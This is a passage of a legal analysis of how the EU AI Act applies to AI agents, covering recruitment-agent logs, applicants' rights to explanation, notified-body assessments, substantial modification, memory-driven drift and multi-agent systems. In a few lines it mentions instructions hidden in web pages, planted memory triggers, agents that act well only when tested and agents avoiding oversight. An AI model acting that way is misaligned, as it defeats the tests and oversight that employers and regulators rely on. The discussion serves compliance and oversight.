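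The AI Act leaves the GDPR in place, and the GDPR forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than necessary. Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act also allow other laws, "in particular" data-protection law, to override the six-month minimum for keeping logs. It is unclear when the GDPR would require earlier deletion, since it sets no fixed period and allows data to be kept to meet a legal duty. After six months, the hospital needs another reason to keep them, such as the time limit for discrimination claims.

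The hospital could keep the full record until that time limit expires, then delete whatever identifies the applicant and keep the versions, scores and corrections for monitoring. It should keep the application for as long as the record that refers to it. If it deleted Costa's CV first, nobody could confirm that the agent had misread it. Copying the CV into the log would avoid this, but would store her personal data in two places.

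The logs also contain data about recruiters. The hospital needs to know that R-14 reviewed an application in 14 seconds, but using such figures to rate individual recruiters would turn a record kept for oversight into a tool for monitoring staff. The hospital should decide in advance who may see review times and for what purpose.

### The draft logging standard

The draft standard prEN 18229-1 should give B more guidance. It went out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards lists its planned publication date as 30 May 2027. That would leave the Commission about six months to cite it before Article 12 applies to recruitment agents.

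The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging for AI systems in any sector. Its structure follows Article 12 closely, with clauses on hazardous situations, potential substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and monitoring by the deployer. Other clauses cover storage, retention, log protection and privacy. The draft has no chapter on human oversight, so B cannot expect it to specify how many applications a recruiter should review.

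According to its introduction, the draft sets requirements for determining which events to log, so B will probably get a method for choosing its fields rather than a ready-made list for recruitment. The draft also provides for continually reassessing that choice, so B may have to revise its fields as it learns how the agent fails.

The draft refers to several other standards, including ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* says it defines common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logged events. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation, while the European one adapts it to the AI Act and maps it to the Act's requirements. B will probably need both, and neither was final when Smith wrote in June 2026.

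The European standard may skip the usual formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that allows this for AI standards after a positive enquiry. The drafters then address the enquiry comments in the next version. This saves time, but B might have to build its logs to a first edition with flaws that reviewers have already pointed out.

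### What the hospital and its staff learn

Article 13 requires B to give the hospital concise, complete, correct and clear instructions for use. The instructions must cover the agent's purpose, accuracy, known risks, oversight measures, planned changes and maintenance, and include information that helps recruiters interpret its output. Where appropriate, they must also include the agent's performance for particular groups and the kind of input it needs.

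The instructions could have prevented Costa's rejection. Suppose B had found that the agent correctly extracts work experience from 98% of local applicants' CVs but only 91% of CVs from applicants trained abroad. Article 13 requires B to disclose known circumstances that may affect accuracy, so B should include this result in the instructions and advise recruiters to check foreign experience by hand. Leaving the result out would breach Article 13, but if B disclosed it and the hospital ignored the advice, the hospital would be mainly at fault.

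Article 26(7) also requires the hospital, as an employer, to inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. This duty covers nurses already at the hospital who will apply for internal posts through the agent. It probably does not cover Costa, who is an outside applicant. It is less clear whether the duty covers recruiters, because they operate the agent but it also records their work. The hospital would do well to inform them too.

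### What the applicant can find out

Costa receives her notice under Article 26(11), which requires the hospital to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists in making decisions about them. This duty applies even though a recruiter approved the rejection, because the agent assisted in the decision. It is separate from the disclosure that Article 50 requires when the agent writes to her.

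The article does not specify when the notice is due or how detailed it must be. Recital 93 indicates that the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. The hospital could put the notice on the application form, where applicants would see it before sending their documents. Costa would then know that an agent helps to rank applicants, but not how it ranked her.

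Article 86 also gives her a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the hospital of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than a critical infrastructure system. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, and the person must consider that effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

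Losing a job opportunity is probably significant enough. The hospital might object that it based the decision on R-14's judgement rather than the agent's output. That would be difficult to argue, because the log shows that R-14 accepted the recommendation after 14 seconds. The objection would be stronger if a recruiter had recorded an independent opinion before seeing the ranking.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions based solely on automated processing. If a court considered R-14's approval a mere formality, Costa might have to rely on the GDPR instead. In a credit-scoring case in February 2025, the Court of Justice held that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied, and a complex formula is not enough. A court could well expect something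 similar under Article 86.

Costa would learn almost nothing from an explanation that the hospital "used AI to support the selection and other candidates were more suitable". The hospital could give her a useful explanation by telling her that the agent scored her 50 out of 100 against five criteria, that she lost the most points on intensive care because the agent recognised only one year of experience, and that a recruiter approved the result without changing it. Costa could then point out that she has five years of intensive care experience.

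Article 86 does not entitle her to the log itself, a corrected score or a new decision. She can request her personal data under the GDPR and ask the hospital to correct mistakes in it. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85 if she has grounds to think someone has breached the Act. The authority must take her complaint into account in its supervision and can demand the logs, but it does not have to decide whether she should get an interview.

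The hospital should also search its records for other applications that mention a UCI. If it finds 11 more nurses whom the agent marked down for the same reason, it should review their cases and inform B. If the error means that the agent does not comply with the Act, Article 20 requires B to correct it immediately and inform its other customers. The 11 nurses have the same right to an explanation as Costa, but they may never ask for one because they have no reason to suspect a mistake.

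## Agents that need an outside assessor

B assesses its own recruitment agent, but the providers of some other agents have to involve a notified body. Firm C sells an agent to football stadiums that identifies banned fans in the crowd by their faces. Firm D sells an agent to hospitals that reads lung scans, checks them against the patient's records and proposes a diagnosis. Each agent combines its provider's own image software with A's language model, which plans the steps.

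### When a face-recognition agent needs a notified body

C's agent compares every visitor's face with photographs of banned fans. When it finds a match, it alerts the stewards, looks up the ticket and drafts an incident report. This is remote biometric identification. Point 1 of Annex III lists it as high-risk where the law permits it, so C must first establish that a stadium may legally identify people in a crowd this way. Point 1 also covers emotion recognition and sorting people by sensitive characteristics. It does not cover a system at a door that only checks whether an employee is who she claims to be.

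For these systems, Article 43(1) offers a choice between internal control and the procedure in Annex VII, which involves a notified body. C has this choice only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, C must use a notified body if:

- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available
- C has not applied the standard, or has applied only part of it
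- common specifications exist but C has not applied them
- the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, in which case the duty concerns only the restricted part

The first situation applies now, because the only cited standard, EN 18286, does not cover the requirements for the agent itself. If this is still the case on 2 December 2027, C will need a notified body, however good its own tests are.

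By then, the Commission might have cited standards on logging and cybersecurity but not on data or human oversight. Article 43(1) does not specify whether C could then assess itself. The equivalent rule for regulated products requires standards "covering all requirements", and C could argue that the absence of those words from Article 43(1) is deliberate. The better reading is that standards "do not exist" for the requirements not yet covered. Otherwise, C could approve its own face matching once the Commission had cited a single standard on logging.

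Common specifications could substitute for the missing harmonised standards. Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt them when the standards organisations miss their deadline, as they have, but only if it doesn't expect a suitable standard to be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. That may be hard to show while draft standards are progressing.

### What the notified body examines

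C applies to one notified body and declares that it has not submitted the same application to another. The notified body first checks C's quality management system against Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation, which has the same minimum contents as B's file.

Where relevant, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data it needs for the task. It can require further evidence or tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if C's tests do not satisfy it. It can demand access to the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

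C can hand over its photographs and its face-matching software, but not A's weights or training data. Annex VII does not explain how a notified body obtains material that belongs to a supplier. C's written agreement with A under Article 25(4) should therefore also cover access for the notified body. If A refuses, the notified body may have to rely on tests of the whole agent, and could refuse a certificate if these leave too much unexplained.

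If the agent passes, the notified body issues a certificate. Certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for Annex I products, and the notified body can renew them after a reassessment. If it refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons, and C can appeal. If the refusal was due to the training data, C must retrain the system before applying again. Notified bodies must tell one another about refusals, so C cannot hide a refusal by applying to a different one.

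C still signs the declaration of conformity and remains responsible for the agent. The notified body's identification number follows the CE marking, so a stadium operator can tell an outside assessment from a provider's own. Afterwards, the notified body audits C periodically and can visit the premises where C develops the agent or run more tests. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the agent no longer complies.

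### Assessments by public authorities

C can normally choose any notified body designated for its type of system. But if C sells the agent to the police or to immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. That authority has no commercial reason to please C, but it may later be reluctant to find fault with a system it approved.

The AI Office is similarly responsible for any outside assessment that the systems it supervises need before sale, under Article 75(1e), which the European Parliament and Council added in 2026. The Commission must entrust the assessment to a notified body acting on its behalf, and can withdraw the task at once if that body performs badly. The provider pays the notified body directly.

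This power covers few systems, because only the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III and regulated products under Annex I may need outside assessment. Article 75(1) excludes those products where the AI Office is competent because one company made both the model and the system. The power therefore applies mainly to biometric systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model or that are integrated into very large online platforms or search engines. Once suitable standards exist, providers of these systems could apply them and choose internal control instead.

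| Agent | Who is responsible for the outside assessment |
|---|---|
| C's stadium agent, built on A's model | A notified body that C chooses |
| A similar stadium agent, built and sold by A | The AI Office, through a notified body |
| Emotion recognition in a very large online platform | The AI Office, through a notified body |
| C's agent, sold to the police | The market surveillance authority |
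| D's diagnostic agent | A notified body for medical devices |

The amendments leave one overlap, which arises when A sells its own face-recognition agent to the police. Article 43(1) assigns the assessment to the market surveillance authority, but Article 75(1e) assigns it to the AI Office. The exception for police forces in Article 75(1) does not resolve the overlap, because it covers systems the police provide rather than systems they buy.

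For A, the main practical difference is that the Commission appears to choose the assessor. A notified body that hopes for repeat business has some reason to be lenient with the company that picked it. Article 75(1e) weakens that incentive, but only for a few systems.

### A diagnostic agent that is also a medical device

D's agent is itself a medical device. Under EU medical-device law, a notified body generally has to assess software that informs diagnoses, which makes the agent high-risk under Article 6(1). An agent built into a scanner only to book appointments would probably not be high-risk. Since the 2026 amendments, systems used solely for convenience or efficiency do not count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

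Under the amended Article 43(3), D follows the medical-device procedure, and the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it, so D needs no separate assessment. The Annex VII rules on access to data and models, additional tests and retraining also apply, and the amendments added the review of the quality management system and the later audits. D's provider can build the AI Act's quality-management requirements into the system it already runs for medical devices, and sign one declaration covering both laws.

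Some AI Act requirements may be limited where product law already gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission must adopt delegated acts specifying these cases by 2 August 2027, and guidelines on combining the two sets of rules are due a day earlier. D would then have a year to adjust before the requirements for Annex I systems apply.

If D's agent also decides which emergency patients doctors see first, it falls within Annex III as well. That use alone would allow internal control, but Article 43(3) now states that the medical-device procedure prevails. The article does not settle which starting date applies. The Annex III requirements begin eight months before the Annex I requirements, so D would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

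The rule is harder to interpret for products whose makers can avoid outside assessment by following product standards. Under Article 43(3), the maker of a toy robot whose AI stops it before it hits a child can avoid outside assessment only if the maker has also applied AI standards or common specifications covering all the high-risk requirements. But the same paragraph also says that a maker need not choose outside assessment merely because the product contains a high-risk safety component. With no AI standards to apply, the toymaker could read the paragraph as either requiring outside assessment or not. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council describe relying on harmonised standards to comply with both the AI Act and product law, which slightly favours the reading that requires outside assessment.

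### The 18-month rule for existing notified bodies

Notified bodies for medical devices can assess compliance with the AI requirements before they are designated under the AI Act, if the authority that vetted them has already checked their independence, conflicts of interest, professional competence and in-house AI expertise. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, 18 months after the amendments entered into force.

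According to the recitals, these bodies should have this power "for 18 months". It would then expire about six months before D's agent has to comply, so it would be useful only for early assessments. But Article 43(3) sets a deadline only for the application, and a recital cannot override an article, so a notified body that applies in time can probably continue while the authority considers its application. This is less certain because, under Annex XIV, only bodies designated under the AI Act may carry out conformity assessments.

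### Is there a code for agents?

The codes in Annex XIV, which limit what each notified body may assess, fall into three sets: regulated products, biometric systems and the underlying technology. Authorities can combine them, so C and D would need assessors with codes such as these:

| What the code describes | C's stadium agent | D's diagnostic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use or product | AIB 0201, remote biometric identification | AIP 0111, medical devices |
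| Image software | AIH 0204, image and video | AIH 0204, image and video |
| Language model | AIH 0301, generative AI | AIH 0301, generative AI |
| Agent | Possibly AIH 0401 | Possibly AIH 0401 |

No code covers a general-purpose model by itself, but AIH 0301 covers systems built on such models. AIH 0401, the code that mentions agentic AI, covers only technologies "not covered by other codes". Read literally, this excludes any agent that runs on a language model. Most current agents run on one, so under that reading the mention of agentic AI would have little effect.

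Until the Commission clarifies this, C should look for a notified body that holds both codes. Otherwise, someone could later argue that the assessor had no authority to issue the certificate. The Commission can amend the list by delegated act.

### Whether there will be enough assessors

It is unclear how many notified bodies member states had designated under the AI Act by early December 2026. The Commission must publish a current list of these bodies and what each may assess, so C can at least check whether a particular body qualifies.

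Designation of notified bodies started slowly. Pinto (2025) found in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, which include the notifying authorities that vet and designate notified bodies. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries are late in appointing the authorities needed for AI-enabled medical devices. After a national authority approves an applicant, the Commission and other member states have two weeks to object if the applicant holds an accreditation certificate, and two months if it does not.

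Notified bodies can subcontract specialised work, such as test attacks on an agent, if the provider agrees. This might ease a shortage, but notified bodies still need enough expertise of their own to judge the results, and they remain fully responsible for them.

If C cannot find an assessor in December 2027, it cannot lawfully launch a new face-recognition agent. Under Article 46, however, an authority can temporarily authorise a system without a completed assessment for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. Routine checks for banned fans would rarely qualify. A shortage of assessors would also give C a strong reason to launch before the deadline and use the exemption for systems already on the market.

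### What an outsider could find

Suppose 40,000 people attend a match, and C's software is less accurate on the faces of 4,000 of them. It wrongly flags 0.5% of that group (20 people) and 0.1% of everyone else (36 people). The group makes up a tenth of the crowd but more than a third of those wrongly flagged.

C tested the software on 300 photographs from this group and saw no false alarms. With a true false-alarm rate of 0.5%, C had about a 22% chance of seeing none, and it had little commercial reason to look further. A notified body could object to the small sample and test 6,000 photographs of its own. It would expect about 30 false alarms, compared with six if the rate for this group were the same as for everyone else.

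An outsider could also try situations that C's developers had not considered. For example, the notified body could simulate an alert, delay the second of the two required human confirmations, and see whether the agent cancels the ticket anyway. It could compare the agent's log with the messages the system sent. During an audit, it might find a failed test that C had left out of its file.

B could run all these checks on its own agent, but under internal control no independent party has to ask for them. Expiry dates also help, because C must undergo a new review every few years even if nobody complains.

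An Annex VII assessment still starts with C's own file. A notified body that accepts the 300 photographs has no duty to test the agent itself and would miss the problem. It may also lack access to A's model and, like B, it has no agreed pass mark. There is no track record either, because the high-risk requirements do not yet apply to any provider. When national authorities vet applicants, they should check whether the staff can run and attack an agent as well as review its documentation.

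## An agent that changes after its assessment

Suppose firm B finishes assessing its recruitment agent in January 2028 and sells it to the hospital. By July, the agent has changed in three ways. Firm A has replaced the agent's language model with a newer version. B has added a tool that searches the web for applicants' professional profiles. The agent also keeps notes on how recruiters correct its rankings, and those notes now influence how it ranks new applicants.

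B signed its declaration of conformity for the January version. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment if a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification, even if B sells no further copies and the hospital keeps using the agent.

### When a modification is substantial

Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or alter the intended purpose the provider assessed. A change planned in that assessment is therefore not a substantial modification, however large it is.

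The hardest word to interpret is "affect". The European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. This wording covers many more changes than the article does. The article prevails over the recital, but B would still need test results to show that a change did not affect compliance.

The concept of substantial modification comes from EU product law, which the Commission explains in its Blue Guide. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper for the think tank CERRE, reduces the guide's test to a rule of thumb. A change is substantial if the first risk assessment did not cover it, it makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way, and the maker has to add safeguards. The provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. As of June 2026,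 the Commission had yet to publish its own guidelines on substantial modification.

Suppose B promised in its January file only to "keep the agent up to date". A's new model then probably requires a new assessment, because B tested accuracy and bias with the old one. B could retest the agent, find every result within its original thresholds and argue that compliance was unaffected. Article 3(23) leaves room for that argument, but Recital 128 supports a new assessment. Schnurr discusses a similar case, in which a vendor swaps the model inside a recruitment system and accuracy changes significantly. He concludes that the answer depends on which changes the initial assessment anticipated.

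The profile search clearly requires a new assessment. It brings in data that B has never checked for bias, and whether someone has an online profile may reflect their age more than their ability. It also exposes the agent to instructions hidden in web pages. Adding a second calendar service would not require a new assessment if the service handled the same data with the same permissions.

The agent needs a new assessment if the notes have changed its rankings enough to affect accuracy or fairness. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits an agent that ranks people differently because of stored corrections, even if nobody has altered the model. B planned the memory but did not plan how it would affect applicants.

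For B, a new assessment means repeating internal control with an updated file. But if a face-recognition agent has a notified body's certificate, Annex VII requires its provider to tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

### What B can settle in advance

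B could avoid some reassessments with a more detailed plan. Article 3(23) excludes planned changes from the definition of a substantial modification. Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider determined at the initial assessment how the system and its performance would change. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires B to describe these changes and the technical measures that keep the agent compliant.

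| Part of the agent | What B could fix in January |
|---|---|
| Model | The agent uses only numbered versions that B has tested |
| Prompts | B numbers each set of instructions and can restore earlier ones |
| Tools | A closed list states which data each tool may use and what it may do |
| Memory | The agent may store interview preferences for 90 days, but not reasons for rejecting people |
| Performance | B sets acceptable ranges for accuracy, stability and gaps between groups |
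| Tests | A fixed set of tests runs after each change, and a named person can block the release |

B also needs A's cooperation. If A replaces its model without notice, B cannot test the new version before it ranks real applicants. B's supply agreement should therefore require A to keep both versions available for several months.

The limits on memory also help protect personal data. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish data protection authority wants agents' memory separated by user and processing activity, with strict retention periods and the ability to erase personal data. B should therefore keep the hospital's notes separate from other customers' notes.

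Under this plan, B could switch to A's new model without a new assessment if all results stayed within the ranges. The profile search would still need a new assessment because it is not on the list of tools.

Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad plan saves later work, but B must have evidence for everything it covers. A plan that allowed "any useful tool" would be too vague for an authority to check.

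The plan should also cover changes the hospital can make. Schnurr's example is an employer that adjusts scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings. If B has tested a permitted range of settings, adjustments within that range are foreseen. If the hospital bypasses the limits and substantially modifies the agent, the hospital becomes its provider. Using the agent for more kinds of job is harder to classify, because the use remains within recruitment but the applicants may differ from those in B's tests.

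Small updates can also add up. If each of five updates widens the gap between men and women by 0.6 percentage points, no single update looks alarming, but together they widen it by three points. B should therefore compare every version with both its predecessor and the January version. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments to catch such accumulation, but acknowledges the extra burden.

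Schnurr notes that trying out a modified system inside a product already on sale may count as deployment. This could apply to B even if it tries an unassessed version on only a few real applicants and calls this testing. Article 60 allows testing in real-world conditions, but requires safeguards that include a testing plan, registration and informed consent.

### Comparing the agent before and after

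In July, B tests whether the new model or the stored notes have made the agent less fair to nurses who trained abroad. It writes 4,000 pairs of applications that differ only in where the nurse trained. It runs the pairs through the old and new models, each both with an empty memory and with a copy of the hospital's memory. Using a copy keeps invented applicants out of the hospital's notes. B leaves the profile search switched off.

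As in B's earlier bias test, the agent passes only if the entire 95% confidence interval for the gap is below four percentage points.

| Version | Shortlisted, trained locally | Shortlisted, trained abroad | Gap in points (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, empty memory | 1,160 | 1,112 | 1.2 (−0.8 to 3.2) | Pass |
| New model, empty memory | 1,180 | 1,128 | 1.3 (−0.7 to 3.3) | Pass |
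| Old model, hospital's memory | 1,188 | 1,004 | 4.6 (2.6 to 6.6) | Fail |
| New model, hospital's memory | 1,200 | 1,000 | 5.0 (3.0 to 7.0) | Fail |

The new model barely changes the gap, but the memory widens it by more than three points with either model. With the new model, chance alone would produce an increase this large in about one comparison in 100. B would have missed the problem if it had monitored only the overall shortlisting rate, which fell from 28.4% in the January version to 27.5%.

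B reads the notes and finds that recruiters often moved foreign-trained nurses down the list while waiting for the nursing register to confirm their licences. The agent had treated these temporary moves as a general preference for ranking such nurses lower. B can delete these notes and stop the agent from storing such corrections. If B wants to keep the memory as it is, it must reduce the gap and assess the agent again.

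### Can an agent with untraceable drift comply?

The notes changed the agent's behaviour gradually, without anyone deciding to change it. Nannini and colleagues call this behavioural drift. Besides memory, they mention agents that discover new ways of combining tools or develop strategies to avoid oversight. They claim that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market.

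Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider must be able to show that its agent still behaves as it did when assessed. Agents vary from one run to the next, so the provider needs records of the tools, memory and rules in force at each moment to tell drift from ordinary variation. Without these records, it cannot know whether the agent has left the assessed limits. They conclude that an agent whose drift cannot be traced fails the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale.

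They also argue that the Blue Guide's test does not fit drift. The test applies to a distinct change, such as a software update, after which someone makes the product available again. Article 43(4) partly solves this problem, since it requires a new assessment whether or not the modified system is distributed further. However, it does not specify when a gradual change becomes a modification, so B has to set that threshold itself.

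The claim was premature as a statement of current law because the high-risk requirements did not yet apply when Nannini and colleagues made it in April 2026. The later amendments postponed those requirements for recruitment agents until December 2027.

The best reply to the underlying argument is that B can control drift without tracing its cause. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, not a full explanation of every change. B could run its paired test every month on a copy of the hospital's memory and restore an earlier memory whenever a result left the permitted range. It would then catch the unfair rankings even without knowing which note caused them. A study by Rath, which Nannini and colleagues cite, partly supports this reply. Rath found that drift in multi-agent systems is measurable, though it worsens unevenly and current monitoring tools are not designed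 to detect it.

This reply has limits, because B's tests detect only the changes they measure. Someone could plant a note that alters rankings only when a particular employer's name appears, and an agent that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. With monthly tests, the agent could also rank several hundred people unfairly before the next one.

Nannini and colleagues are right about agents whose providers cannot reliably detect harmful changes. But B can largely avoid that situation by fixing the model version, limiting the agent to a set list of tools and restricting its memory. The problem is harder to avoid for agents that accumulate memory freely and choose their own tools, because their providers would struggle to define what the original assessment covered. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving regular snapshots of the agent's state, monitoring it against the assessed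 baseline and setting thresholds that trigger a reassessment. B's plan already includes most of these measures.

### Retraining a general-purpose model

B might also fine-tune A's model to treat foreign qualifications more fairly. That could make B the provider of a general-purpose model, with its own duties under Chapter V. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

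The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use computing power as an indicator and set the cutoff at a third of the original training compute. If A used 3 × 10^25 operations, B's cutoff would be 10^25. Fine-tuning on recruitment data might take 10^21 operations, one ten-thousandth of the cutoff. If B cannot find out or estimate A's figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

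The compute used to modify a model is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of how much the model's behaviour changes, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove its safeguards. The Joint Research Centre has described more direct methods, such as comparing the capabilities of the original and modified models or their answers to individual questions. The Commission can revise the one-third figure without new legislation because it is in guidelines rather than the Act, so a company close to the threshold should check the current version.

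Even above the compute threshold, B's duties cover only its modification. For example, B would have to document its own training data but not A's. Below the threshold, B must still determine whether the fine-tuning is a substantial modification of the agent, which depends more on the effect on applicants than on the compute used.

### Monitoring and incident reports

B's monitoring under Article 72 must show whether the agent continues to comply throughout its life. Lawmakers originally planned a compulsory template for the monitoring plan, but the European Parliament and Council made the template voluntary in the 2026 amendments so that providers could adapt monitoring to their own organisation.

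One hospital will rarely have enough data to tell whether the agent is unfair. Suppose the agent proposes interviews for 52 of 400 locally trained applicants and 8 of 100 trained abroad. The gap is five percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to 11.3, so there may be no real difference. B could combine results from many customers, if data-protection law allows it, and continue its paired tests.

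If monitoring reveals a serious incident, Article 73 requires B to report it to the market surveillance authority where it happened. B must report as soon as it has established a link to the agent, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates run from when B, or where applicable the hospital, becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
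| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The unfair rankings could be a serious incident if they breached EU rules against discrimination, which protect a fundamental right. B would then normally have 15 days to report it. If the same fault harmed applicants in several member states, it might count as a widespread infringement, and B would have only two days. B can send an incomplete first report and add the details later.

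It is less clear when B becomes aware of an incident that consists of a statistical pattern. One unusual monthly result may be chance, but B could hardly claim to be unaware after the July comparison. B should decide in advance which result triggers an investigation and record when it gets such a result.

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting template in September 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) says the guidance covers what counts as a serious incident, who must do what, and how the duty relates to reporting under other EU laws. The firm expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. Articles 72 and 73 have applied since 2 August 2026, but they will affect recruitment agents only once the classification rules apply in December 2027.

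### Corrective action and fines

If B has reason to think that the agent no longer complies, Article 20 requires B to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the agent immediately and to inform its customers. If the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, B must also inform the authorities and investigate the causes.

Clearing the memory would be the quickest correction, but it could destroy evidence. Article 73 forbids B, during its investigation, to alter the agent in a way that could hinder a later search for the cause before informing the authorities. B should therefore save a protected copy of the memory and logs, switch the function off and tell the authorities before it changes anything else. Restoring the January version does not require a new assessment, because B has already assessed it, but redesigning the memory might.

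An authority can fine B up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for skipping a required assessment or failing to correct the agent. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendments extend this to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. A small provider with a turnover of €20 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €600,000. Giving an authority false information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

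The penalty for a late incident report is less clear. Article 99(4), which sets the €15 million maximum, does not list Articles 72 and 73. It does cover B's quality management system, which must include monitoring and reporting procedures, so B could face a fine up to that maximum if it had none. The penalty for a single late report may depend on national law. The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office broader power over the systems it supervises, allowing it to fine any infringement of the Act, including those that Article 99(4) does not list. A could therefore pay more than B for a late report if A sold the same agent itself.

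### Agents already on the market

If B had sold the first copy before 2 December 2027, Article 111(2) would exempt it from these duties until the agent's design changed significantly, or until August 2030 at the latest for an agent intended for public authorities. Only changes from 2 December 2027 onwards count, so B could make significant changes in November 2027 without losing the exemption.

The recital on this exemption gives two inconsistent tests, first that the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", then that a "significant change" ends it. The article uses the second test, so B could correct a spelling mistake without losing the exemption. Under recital 177 of the original Act, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

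That equivalence is hard to apply, because a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial assessment, and an exempt agent never had an initial assessment. An authority would have to reconstruct the agent's original design from old documentation, which B had no duty under the Act to keep. The profile search would probably end the exemption, and so would a new model that changed how the agent ranks people.

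Drift is the most doubtful case. If stored notes gradually make an exempt agent unfair, its design has arguably not changed, even though its behaviour has. If so, B could keep selling the agent to private employers without assessing it, monitoring it under Article 72 or reporting the unfair rankings under Article 73. Rejected applicants would still have rights under equality and data-protection law, but they might find it hard to prove what the agent had done without the logs that the Act requires for high-risk systems.

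## Several agents combined in one system

Suppose firm B replaces its recruitment agent with five smaller agents. One coordinates the work and the other four each do part of it. B makes two of the five and buys the rest from firms E and F.

| Agent | What it does | Maker | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating | Assigns tasks, collects results and decides the next step | B | A's |
| Reading | Extracts qualifications and experience from applications | E | A's |
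| Scoring | Scores applicants against the hospital's criteria and ranks them | B | A's |
| Checking | Looks up licences and reviews each score for mistakes | E | A's |
| Messaging | Writes to applicants and books interviews | F | Another developer's |

Dividing the work lets B give each agent only the permissions it needs, so the reading agent, which handles text from strangers, has no access to email. B can also replace one agent without rebuilding the others. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in finance, where an adviser agent relies on separate agents for data analysis, trading analysis, execution and risk. Schnurr expects that agentic systems will often take this form.

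### Why splitting the work does not avoid high-risk status

Some of these agents would probably escape the high-risk rules if their makers sold them separately. The reading agent turns CVs into structured data, which is a narrow procedural task. A messaging agent that only acknowledges applications and schedules interviews could also qualify for an exception. The scoring agent could not, because it ranks people.

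B might therefore try to confine its duties to the scoring agent, or divide the scoring as well. One agent could count years of experience, another list missing certificates, and a third compare qualifications with the job description. Ordinary software would then add up the results, producing a ranking even though none of the three agents would rank anyone.

Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft guidelines on Annex III treats several AI systems within a more complex one as a single system for classification if their "combined intended purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision". The Commission assesses split architectures as a whole to prevent circumvention. It applies the same principle to agents that coordinate through linked actions if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. B's combination is therefore one high-risk system, and the exception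 that could have applied to the reading agent alone no longer applies.

The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft the same way. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, expects the rule to discourage providers from designing components to fall outside the high-risk category, but thinks some strictly procedural or preparatory functions may still do so.

Under paragraph 76, a procedural function can keep its exception if it is genuinely separable and its outputs do not materially influence an individual case. If F's messaging agent only sends texts that a recruiter has approved, B could argue that it is separable. If the agent also summarises applicants' replies for the scoring agent, it influences the ranking and the argument fails. An agent that books the hospital's meeting rooms is outside the system, since it works independently and contributes nothing to the selection.

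Paragraph 90 is hard to reconcile with this. Read literally, it excludes any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems" from the exception, even one that influences no decision. Paragraph 76 would then be pointless for agents. Paragraph 90 also cites paragraph 72, but that paragraph is about the term "natural persons". So the Commission probably meant paragraph 75 and its condition about a high-risk purpose. The final guidelines should correct the reference and repeat the condition.

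The whole-system rule is sensible, but it comes from a non-binding draft, and the Act does not define where one AI system ends and another begins. B would gain little if a court rejected the rule, because the scoring agent would still be high-risk and B would still have to manage the risk that other agents give the scoring agent wrong data.

### Who is the provider of the whole

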